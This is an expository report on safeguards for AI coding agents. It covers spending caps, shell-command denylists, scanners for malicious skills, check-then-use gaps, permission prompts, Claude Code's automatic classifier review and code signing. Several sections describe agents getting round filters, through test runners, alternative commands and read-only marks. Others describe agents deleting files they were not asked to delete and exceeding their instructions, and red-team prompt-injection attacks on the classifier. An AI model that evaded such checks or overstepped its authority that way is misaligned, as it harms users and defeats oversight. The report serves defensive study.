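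The estimate in the first step is hard to get right. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, so a harness with $1 left might block a call that would have cost 20 cents. The estimate can instead be too low for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit may not cover.

The harness also has to check an agent's budget often enough to enforce it. *GateTruth* (2026), a study of benchmarks for chip design, describes a harness that checks the budget only between calls, so one long model call or tool run can exceed it before the next check.

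A counter in the harness also misses any call that doesn't pass through the harness. If the model's script finds the key for a paid service, it can call that service directly. A proxy that holds the key and makes the script's calls can count them all. The service provider may also offer its own limit, which code on the developer's machine can't bypass. According to Khan, Amazon's Bedrock service can cut off access when spending reaches a threshold, but it can't divide that limit among the agents in one session.

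### Which products set limits by default

Many libraries for building agents can limit the number of turns. Hou and colleagues list such settings in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. They found faults in projects built with each of these, because developers had left out a limit, set it badly or put it on the wrong loop. For example, a limit of ten turns on a subagent does little if the parent can restart it forever. A turn limit is also a poor substitute for a spending limit, since one turn may cost a hundred times as much as another.

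There is little evidence about which finished agent products cap spending by default. Khan's collection leaves out closed products such as Cursor and Replit Agent, and Hou and colleagues examined other people's projects built with the libraries, not the default settings of commercial agents. An operator shouldn't assume that a product has a spending cap, or that the cap covers its subagents. The operator can test this by setting a cap of a few cents, giving the agent a task that needs several subagents, and comparing the provider's bill with the cap.

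## Can dangerous code be recognised before it runs?

Sandboxes, narrow credentials and resource limits reduce the damage that bad code can do when it runs. A host could instead inspect code beforehand and refuse to run anything dangerous. One way is to prove that a program has a stated property, for example that it never reads outside its own memory. Such a proof can be certain, but it covers only that property. The host could also try to judge directly whether the program is harmful, but this is a guess and may be wrong.

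### What a host can prove

The Java bytecode verifier proved certain properties of a program before it ran. Java's abstract machine keeps intermediate values on a stack. To add two numbers, a program puts both on the stack, and the add instruction replaces them with their sum. According to a patent abstract on uspto.report, the verifier looked for instructions that would process data of the wrong type, and for sequences that would take more values off the stack than it held or put on more than it had room for. An applet that put an ordinary number on the stack and then used it as a reference to an object would be forging a pointer into memory, so the verifier would reject it. Because the verifier had already made these checks, the interpreter could skip them and run the program faster.

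Coglio (2003), in *Improving the official specification of Java bytecode verification*, warned that gaps in the official rules could lead to verifiers that let attackers break Java's security or that rejected legitimate programs. Some wrong rejections are unavoidable because, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. A cautious verifier therefore rejects whatever it can't prove safe, including some harmless programs.

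Proof-carrying code gives the hard part of the work to the sender. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described the method in 1997:

1. The host publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may read only certain memory addresses.
2. The sender writes a formal proof that the program obeys the policy, and sends the program and the proof together.
3. The host works out from the program it received what would have to be true for the policy to hold.
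4. It checks that the proof establishes exactly that, one step at a time, and runs the program only if every step is valid.

Finding a proof can be slow, but checking one is quick and mechanical. The host doesn't need cryptography or an outside authority. If someone alters the program on the way, either the proof no longer matches the program and the host rejects it, or the altered program still obeys the policy. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied the idea to operating system kernels that accept code from ordinary programs.

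The host doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, so a language model could in principle supply one with its code. Someone would still have to write the policy. *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* explains that a policy specifies how a program may interact with the host. One such policy is "It may delete files in this folder." The agents described earlier deleted a password backup while tidying a folder. A program that deletes the backup and one that deletes only junk files both obey this policy, and the Java verifier would accept both because they call the delete function correctly. Whether the user wants the backup deleted depends on what it contains and why they kept it, and neither fact is in the program.

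### Why lists of commands fail

Coding agents more often screen a command by its text. The harness typically checks each shell command against a denylist and an allowlist. It refuses any command on the denylist, even if the allowlist also permits it, and refers commands on neither list to the user or, in some products, to a classifier.

A command's text shows which program will start, but not everything that program will do. Many ordinary programs can start other programs. For example, a build tool runs the commands listed in a project's files, and a test runner executes whatever the test files contain. The agent with the failing test needs the test runner and can also edit the tests, so an operator who puts the test runner on the allowlist permits any code the model writes into a test. IBM's testers used the same weakness to get past the GitHub assistant's list of approved commands.

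Many programs can do the same job, so a denylist also has to cover all of them. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) measured how often real lists fail to do so. They collected 1,709 denylists, with 13,332 rules, from public GitHub projects that used Claude Code, OpenCode or OpenAI's Codex. They considered seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, and changing its permissions or its owner.

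Their system, ShellSieve, tests a list as follows:

1. A language model reads a command's documentation and proposes ways to use the command for one of the seven operations.
2. ShellSieve runs each proposal in a sandbox containing marker files. For a read, it checks whether the secret text in a marker file appears in the output. For a deletion, it checks whether the file has gone.
3. If a proposal fails, the model sees the error and can try again, up to five times.
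4. ShellSieve compares the results with the denylist. If the list blocks one command that performs an operation but allows another that does the same thing, the list is fragile for that operation.

Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the operation. The study ran the commands, so the results don't depend on a model's prediction of what a command can do. The true rates may be higher, because the model probably missed some commands and the study left out network access. Popular projects did somewhat better for some operations, but only 11 projects had at least 1,000 GitHub stars.

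Claude Code's automatic mode has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, so that a user's allowlist can't approve them without a further check. Chen and Lin also found that this list, which Anthropic maintains, omitted a program that can start a shell and is found on every Unix-like system. They reported the omission to Anthropic, which was still reviewing it when they wrote the paper.

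The lists tended to miss less common commands, though how common a command was made almost no difference for deletion. They also tended to miss commands that could perform several of the operations, which got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. Chen and Lin had also suspected that the lists missed commands whose abilities were hidden, but found the opposite. Most of the overlooked commands have a short public help page that mentions the relevant operation. Those pages are probably in a language model's training data. The experiment cost only $25 in model use.

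Completing the lists by hand is hardly practical. On a standard Debian Linux system, the lists needed an average of 217 more commands each to block reading completely. Many of those commands have legitimate uses, and installing more software would add more commands to block.

The study assumes that anyone who blocked one way of deleting files meant to block them all, which may be unfair to people who only wanted to prevent a common accident. But it is doubtful that such a block would prevent even accidents with an agent, because a model that can't use one command may well try another to finish its task. In the tests described earlier, models usually got around a read-only mark even without an attacker.

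### How accurate scanners for skills are

A host has more time to inspect a skill, because the publisher finishes it before anyone installs it. Some scanners match a skill's files against rules or known malware. Others use a language model to read the instructions and scripts together and judge their purpose.

A harmful skill is hard to recognise before it runs because a useful one may do the same things. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that network access and running commands are normal for a skill that deploys software but not for one that processes documents. A scanner therefore has to check whether an action fits the skill's stated purpose.

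In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 skills they took to be harmless. They found 703 of the malicious skills in circulation, took 27 from the scanners' own test files, and had a language model write the other 3,214. They ran each generated skill in a container with a real coding agent and kept it only if they found evidence of the intended attack or the agent recognised and refused the malicious instruction.

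| Scanner | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

If malicious skills are rare, most of the alarms raised by Sentry's scanner would be false. Suppose that 1% of a marketplace's 10,000 skills are malicious. At the rates in the table, the scanner would find about 98 of the 100 malicious skills but also flag about 2,300 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 25 would be correct. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, would raise only about 10 false alarms but miss 78 of the malicious skills.

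Most scanners did worse on attacks in a skill's instructions than on attacks in its code. AI-Infra-Guard found 99.2% of the attacks in code but only 74.8% of those in instructions. The paper's abstract says that the best scanner also collapsed on instruction attacks, but its detailed results show that Sentry's scanner still found 97.6% of them. General prompt-injection detectors were little help. One of them, Attention Tracker, flagged every skill in the test, whether or not it was malicious.

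The choice of test changes the ranking. When the test included only the 703 malicious skills from real marketplaces, VirusTotal found 87.9% instead of 21.6%. Two accounts had published 81% of those skills, and most of the skills delivered malware by telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal recognised 99.3% of the malware-delivery skills but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials. Guo and colleagues conclude that tests using only real samples are misleading. That is fair if the aim is to predict how a scanner will handle new attacks, but four-fifths of their malicious samples are synthetic. A marketplace trying to stop current campaigns has good reason to care about the 87.9% detection rate.

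Newer scanners are a little better. The F1 score combines the share of malicious skills a scanner finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Sentry's scanner scored 0.886 on MalSkillBench. Ou and colleagues report 0.905 for their own scanner, which uses small models that can run locally. It scored only 0.807 on a separate collection of confirmed malicious skills from real marketplaces.

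### What the surrounding project shows

Outside a benchmark, nobody knows for certain which skills are malicious, and scanners disagree widely. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners on two marketplaces. The share of skills they flagged ranged from 3.79% for one scanner on Skills.sh to 41.93% for another on ClawHub. Part of that difference could come from the marketplaces offering different skills, so the study also compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

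The disagreement extends to what counts as a safe skill. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *SkillProbe* that over 90% of ClawHub's most popular skills failed their audit, in which a single failed check is enough to block a skill. MalSkillBench's harmless examples were the most downloaded skills from the same marketplace. A skill can fail a strict audit without being malicious, for example because a careless author requested too much access, but some of the "false alarms" in the table above may have been justified.

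Holzbauer and colleagues then checked some of the alarms by examining the project each skill came from. A skill that reads cloud credentials looks suspicious on its own, but less so inside a well-documented project for managing cloud servers. They took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own model-based scanner had flagged as risky, and had a language model compare 2,887 of them with the surrounding code and documentation on GitHub. Only 15, or 0.52%, still seemed suspicious. Each comparison cost about one cent.

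This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but it doesn't show that only 0.52% of flagged skills are dangerous. The final count included only cases where the surrounding project looked suspicious, so a malicious skill in a respectable project could be missed. The model read at most three code files per project, and only the first part of each. Two researchers checked only 18 projects by hand and judged them all benign. The team also left out ClawHub, whose skills have no linked GitHub project. The MalSkillBench team had collected its 703 real malicious skills there. Holzbauer and colleagues accept that an attacker who knew about the method could publish a convincing project around a harmful skill, and they recommend treating a scanner's result as an alert to investigate.

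### When things change after the check

Even a correct check gives little protection if what it checked changes before the code runs. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. In the classic case, a privileged program checks that a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a symbolic link to a protected file, which the program then opens. Programmers can prevent this by combining the check and the use in one operation that nothing can interrupt. They can also open the file first and then check the open file, because changing what the name refers to doesn't affect a file that is already open.

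Agents leave longer gaps because the model has to read one result before it chooses the next action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the problem in web browsers, where an agent selects a button and the page changes before the click arrives. Rashidi compares this problem to the Claude Code flaw that let a project's code run before the user agreed to trust the project.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a set of 66 tasks called TOCTOU-Bench to study the gap between an agent's tool calls. In 56 of the tasks, an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. They tested three defences with the model GPT-4o:

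- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of calls detected 25% of them in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Merging two calls into one tool reduced the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in a simulated workplace chat.

With all three defences, the share of runs that contained a flaw fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to about five, so the estimate is rough. The researchers identified possible flaws by reading the sequence of calls and did not have an attacker exploit them. The shorter gap would help against a change that happens by chance. A hostile program that waits for the first call could still act within 0.07 seconds, so a merged tool should also lock the data or confirm that it hasn't changed.

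For skills, the gap between inspection and use can last for months. Skills.sh downloads each skill from GitHub when a user installs it, so the user may receive a different version from the one the scanners examined. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on two marketplaces that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub projects whose names an attacker could have registered. A marketplace can close this gap by distributing the exact copy it scanned. Similarly, a harness should run the exact copy of a script that it inspected. If it runs the script by name instead, another process may have edited the file since the inspection.

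### When an imperfect filter still helps

People who defend filters reply that no protection is perfect and that several imperfect layers are better than one. Chen and Lin recommend combining command lists with other controls, such as a sandbox.

Combining a command filter with a sandbox works if the sandbox also restricts the commands that the filter fails to recognise. In the failing-test example, a command list might catch a careless attempt to delete the project's history, while a sandbox keeps the login key out of reach of every command, listed or not. The combination doesn't work if the operator gives the agent wider access because the filter seems to make that safe. According to Rashidi, none of the papers on isolation tested its sandbox together with the fragile command lists that projects use.

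A filter also helps more against people who aren't trying to get past it. It can stop common accidents and large campaigns that reuse the same malware, as VirusTotal's results suggest. A determined attacker can practise, because many denylists are public and anyone can download several of the scanners. If a filter stops 90% of hostile commands and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 88%.

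Operators can sometimes avoid guessing which commands are dangerous by restricting access to a resource instead. A denylist meant to keep an agent from reading a password file has to cover more than 200 programs, whereas a sandbox can leave the file out.

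## Do permission prompts protect the host?

When a filter can't determine whether a command is safe, many harnesses prompt the user to decide. Browsers in the 1990s often handled downloaded code the same way. A permission prompt protects the host only if refusing it still prevents the action and the user can tell when to refuse.

### What one "yes" granted in the 1990s

When a web page needed an ActiveX control that wasn't on the computer, Internet Explorer named the control and its signer and asked the user whether to install it. The user could also choose to trust everything from that publisher in future. The signature identified the publisher, but the dialog didn't describe what the control would do.

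Approving an ActiveX control let it do anything the user could, and other people could exploit that permission later. If a publisher marked a control as safe for scripting, scripts on web pages could operate it. According to O'Reilly's *ActiveX Security Criticisms*, most known ActiveX exploits involved controls that publishers had wrongly marked this way. A hostile website could therefore attack a user through a control from an honest publisher.

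Most Java applets ran in a sandbox without prompting the user, but a signed applet could request access outside it. Sun's Java Plug-in then showed the signer's name and let the user refuse, agree for that session or agree permanently. Agreeing typically gave the applet the same access to the computer as the user had.

Repeated dialogs could push people into granting more than they intended. An entry in HCL's *Notes/Domino Fix List* describes a fault in IBM's webmail that made the ActiveX dialog reappear whenever a user opened a new message or closed their mail, even after they had clicked "Yes". Users could stop it only by choosing to always trust content from IBM.

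### A field test with Lotus Notes

Lotus Notes, an email and database program for companies, let users be more selective. A 1996 release introduced execution control lists, according to HCL's *Notes/Domino Fix List*. These lists recorded which kinds of action each signer's programs could perform. If a program tried anything else, Notes showed a warning that named the signer. HCL's *Execution security alert* says the warning could appear several times in a row. An article published by GIAC, a security certification body, judged these controls finer-grained than those in Internet Explorer.

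*Did You Ever Have To Make Up Your Mind?* (Zurko, Kaufman and colleagues, 2002) reports how people in a 500-person organisation responded to unsigned code in Notes. Most users' settings did not allow such code to run. But when a dialog interrupted their work and offered the choice, many of these users ran it anyway, so the option to say yes removed the protection their settings had given them.

The researchers tested people on their own work computers. Zurko later explained on a mailing list that the code was harmless and that the software recorded whether users "fell for" the attack. The Notes test largely avoided two problems with laboratory studies, where people may guess what the study is about or assume that nothing bad can happen.

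Later systems kept leaving such decisions to users. *Microsoft Office Macro Warnings* (2021) describes how Microsoft began blocking macros by default in 2007, but showed a warning that let users enable them in one click. Criminals still spread the Emotet malware through macros from 2014 onwards. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that few people read or understood permission screens when installing apps, and that people tend to accept dialogs that look like boilerplate. But it also cites evidence that a warning's design strongly affects how well it works, so the early failures don't prove that every prompt will fail.

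### One dialog per command

Claude Code originally let the model read files freely and asked for approval before the model changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. This was an improvement on ActiveX because each prompt showed the user the proposed action, and a "yes" covered only that action.

A command's text can mislead a user as easily as it can mislead a filter, though. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these and uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap. These numbers suggest that many users stop reviewing commands altogether, but they can't show how often review fails because people don't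 report every incident.

Users can avoid prompts by telling the harness not to ask again about a certain kind of command, or by switching to a mode that skips the checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how common this had become:

- By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
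- Anthropic says that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python that amounted to much the same thing. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.
- 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

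A rule that allows any Python command is like choosing to always trust an ActiveX publisher. In both cases, the user wants to stop an irritating dialog but also approves programs that nobody has written yet.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reported a rate of about 93%. When Claude presented plans for whole tasks, users rejected 39% of them.

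The approval rate alone doesn't prove that people were careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97. The comparison with plans suggests carelessness more strongly, but people often reject a plan because they would do the work differently, not because it is unsafe. Measuring attention requires showing people requests that they clearly ought to refuse.

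### The study of 1,053 testers

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a specially built coding environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it caused no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

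The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an automated check that uses a language model, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the full results are easy to work out:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
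| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A harness that required approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused those six, or about 5%, of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so people answering ordinary prompts were a poor backup for the classifier.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed the same. The decline fits the idea that people stop paying attention, but fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early on.

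The study has important limits. Anthropic designed it, built the classifier and used the results to justify making automatic review the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, so some may have approved commands they would have refused on their own computers. But people who know someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

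Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, which makes the 89% figure hard to judge. The testers' result is strong evidence that ordinary prompts can fail badly, but developers protecting their own work might refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

To check the result against real use, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users chose their own mode. If they preferred manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would contain more harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

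### Independent evidence

Independent research supports the view that users often approve actions carelessly, though none of it repeats Anthropic's experiment. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

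Careful code review made little difference. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without looking closely. Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who didn't (43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which suggests it isn't only because heavy users hear of more incidents.

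The survey relied on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample. But people rarely exaggerate their own carelessness, so the true figures could well be higher.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals, but it asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient is on the approved list and the file's name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file came from.

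| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information around the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Even with the best version, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took about twice as long to answer as with the ordinary prompt.

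In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

People who were asked about all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of this overreach. For a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. This group blocked only 53.9% of the overreach, so cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't improve people's judgement. A session of 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to matter much, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will make good decisions once the routine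 prompts are gone.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests, and they blocked only about 40% of the overreach overall. People in all three groups still reported feeling highly in control.

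Refusal rates in the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues were much higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. One likely reason is that a large share of the requests in those experiments were bad, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Real coding sessions are more like Anthropic's study in this respect. But the tasks, participants and requests also differed, so nobody yet knows how much of the gap is due to the rarity of bad requests.

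### Code that ran before anyone answered

Even an attentive user can't protect the host if the harness acts before the prompt appears. When a developer opens a new project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Rashidi checked two flaws in this process against the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

Versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the developer accepted the trust dialog (CVE-2025-59536, severity score 8.8). Another flaw let a malicious project send out data, including the developer's Anthropic API key, before the developer confirmed that they trusted the project (CVE-2026-21852, severity score 7.5). Programs use this key to access Anthropic's models. Anthropic fixed the second flaw in version 2.0.65.

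The simplest flaw of this kind, described earlier, let a project's settings run a command before the prompt appeared, so a developer who answered "no" was too late to stop it. Anthropic now advises builders to treat opening a project or loading its configuration as cautiously as a request from the internet.

Even when the order is right, the developer still faces a difficult question, because they may have opened the project to find out whether it is trustworthy. A harness could help by letting them read the files first with all the project's settings switched off.

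### Fewer prompts inside a sandbox

Users don't need to approve an action that can't do serious harm. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in its internal use. Commands run freely inside the sandbox, and the user sees a prompt when a command tries to reach something outside it.

The 84% figure measures interruptions and is not direct evidence about harm. Yan's results suggest that people won't necessarily answer the remaining prompts better. The stronger argument for a sandbox is that it restricts a command even when nobody is paying attention, unless the user has agreed to run that command outside it.

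### Approving a plan

Approving a plan lets a developer think about the task as a whole, which suits the problems developers most often notice. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked it to. Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with them.

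But a plan doesn't determine every later command. A plan to "remove unused files" might sound sensible but not mention the password backup that the agents described earlier deleted. The agent may also read a planted instruction after the user approves the plan. So although plan approval helps prevent misunderstandings, the harness still has to check what the agent does.

Some developers approve actions automatically and watch for trouble instead. Anthropic found that experienced users did this about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching can help a developer stop a mistake that unfolds over several steps, but it won't help if the first bad command deletes a database. A developer running several agents also can't watch them all.

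### Automated review

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks an action before it runs and allows or blocks it. After a block, the model can look for a safer approach or ask the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, though some other configurations still started with manual approval.

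The classifier makes mistakes too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier evaluation, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With only 52 cases, the 17% is a rough estimate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed change doesn't necessarily permit the agent to overwrite the project's history.

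In that evaluation, Anthropic described auto mode as a large improvement on skipping permissions, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. Its August study of paid testers suggests that few people keep up such careful review for long. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns an ideal reviewer.

Outside tests are less conclusive than they appear. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 720 prompt-injection attacks on each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with permissions bypassed, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the test shows more about the models than about the classifier. Anthropic also commissioned Apollo Research to design attacks that would find the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and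 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent evaluation. Its tasks deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised, which is where Anthropic's own examples suggest the classifier is weakest. According to Yan's summary, automated systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority. The tasks are harder than ordinary coding, so they are useful for finding weaknesses but can't predict the miss rate in daily use.

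Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in transparency and user control. Summarising that study in *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) write that commercial products often make users choose between burdensome approvals and automated decisions that they can't easily inspect. For most routine work, automated review is probably the better choice because it doesn't become less careful over time, as users do. It still needs a sandbox to limit the damage from its mistakes.

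### Prompts for rare, irreversible acts

A person should still make some decisions, such as whether an agent may delete an old backup. The classifier's most common mistake was misjudging what the user had agreed to, and asking the user directly can settle that. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

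Among Yan's participants who approved every action, 35% agreed to permanently delete an old work timesheet that they had never asked the assistant to delete. Prompts therefore need to make the consequence clear, as well as being rare. Besides showing the delete command, a prompt could explain that `.env.old` is the only copy of the passwords for a live system and that the user can't undo the deletion. Trusted software should supply those facts where possible, because a model that has misunderstood the task may also describe it wrongly.

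Such a prompt takes longer to read, but this matters less when prompts are few. The most informative prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took about 17 seconds longer than the ordinary one, which would add nearly an hour to a session with 200 prompts but less than a minute and a half to one with five.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that a harness not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired of answering. They also want users to be able to reject an approach and not just a single command, so that the agent doesn't respond by trying another command.

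A harness can require more than a click to allow the worst actions. Anthropic has a category of actions that its classifier should never approve, including sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The agent with the failing test could therefore edit files and run tests in its sandbox without asking. If the agent tried to overwrite the shared repository's history, the harness should stop it and show the developer which branch would change and whose work would be lost.

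## What does a publisher's signature tell the host?

A valid signature is good evidence of where a tool came from, but hosts in the 1990s often treated it as evidence that the tool was safe. Microsoft relied on signatures in 1996 to make ActiveX acceptable, and some researchers now propose similar checks for the skills that agents load. A developer deciding whether to install a new tool often knows little about it except the publisher's name.

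### What the browser checks

Code signing with Authenticode, Microsoft's scheme for ActiveX, works roughly like this:

1. The publisher proves its identity to a certificate authority, such as the company VeriSign. The authority issues a certificate that links the publisher's name to a public key.
2. The publisher computes a digest of the finished program and signs it with the matching private key, which nobody else should have.
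3. The user's browser computes the digest of the file it received and uses the public key to check the signature. If even one byte has changed, the check fails.
4. The browser checks that an authority it recognises issued the certificate. It may also check whether the authority has since revoked it.

Passing these checks shows where the file came from, but its author may still be incompetent or malicious, and the program may still be unsafe on this particular machine. The CERT Coordination Center pointed out that users should ideally decide whether to install an ActiveX control based on what it can do, but ActiveX gave them no good way to find out. The signer might be no better than the user at judging whether the control was safe.

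Even the publisher's name is only as reliable as the authority's work in the first step. In 2001, VeriSign issued certificates in Microsoft Corporation's name to someone outside Microsoft. Microsoft's *Security Bulletin* explained that browsers trust individual certificates, not names, so even users who had chosen to trust Microsoft would see a warning before any code signed with the false certificates ran. But the warning would name Microsoft, so even a careful user might well let the code run.

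VeriSign revoked the certificates, but Internet Explorer didn't check for revocations automatically. According to the CERT Coordination Center, these certificates also didn't contain the address where a browser could check. Microsoft had to write an update to make the revocation work.

### Fred McLain's Exploder

An Authenticode signature identified a program's publisher but did not show that the program was safe to run. In the launch announcement of 7 August, Microsoft (1996) quoted a product manager at the maker of RealAudio, who was pleased that users could "feel confident about where the software came from". On 23 August, a programmer named Fred McLain signed an ActiveX control called Exploder with a certificate that VeriSign had issued to him as an individual publisher. The control waited ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 and, on computers that allowed it, switched off the power.

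The signature was valid and correctly identified McLain. Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) conceded that Authenticode did not check for bugs or malicious intent. Authenticode was meant to make publishers accountable by letting users who suffered damage know whom to pursue. Microsoft expected publishers who had to answer for their code to make it as trustworthy as software sold in shops.

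Microsoft and VeriSign accused McLain of breaking the pledge that publishers made when they got a certificate. After several weeks of argument, VeriSign revoked his certificate, the first time it had done so without the holder's permission. The revocation had little effect at first, because Internet Explorer 3.0 couldn't check for it. Version 3.0.1, released soon afterwards, could check for revoked certificates and warn the user if this option was turned on in the browser's settings.

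According to O'Reilly, supporters of ActiveX thought the incident showed the system working, because the authority had identified a hostile publisher and withdrawn his certificate. Critics replied that the authority could do this only because McLain had been open about what his control did, and that a less honest publisher could have planted a virus and said nothing.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had helped find the early flaws in Java, doubted that signatures provided even accountability. Tech Monitor reported his example of a user who accepts a program signed by X and finds the disk erased a few seconds later. X's program may have erased it, or a program downloaded from Y three days earlier may have waited until then to do so. The evidence that could show which program was responsible was on the erased disk. O'Reilly added that the signer might be in another country,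 beyond the reach of the user's courts, and that it is very hard to prove a program is malicious.

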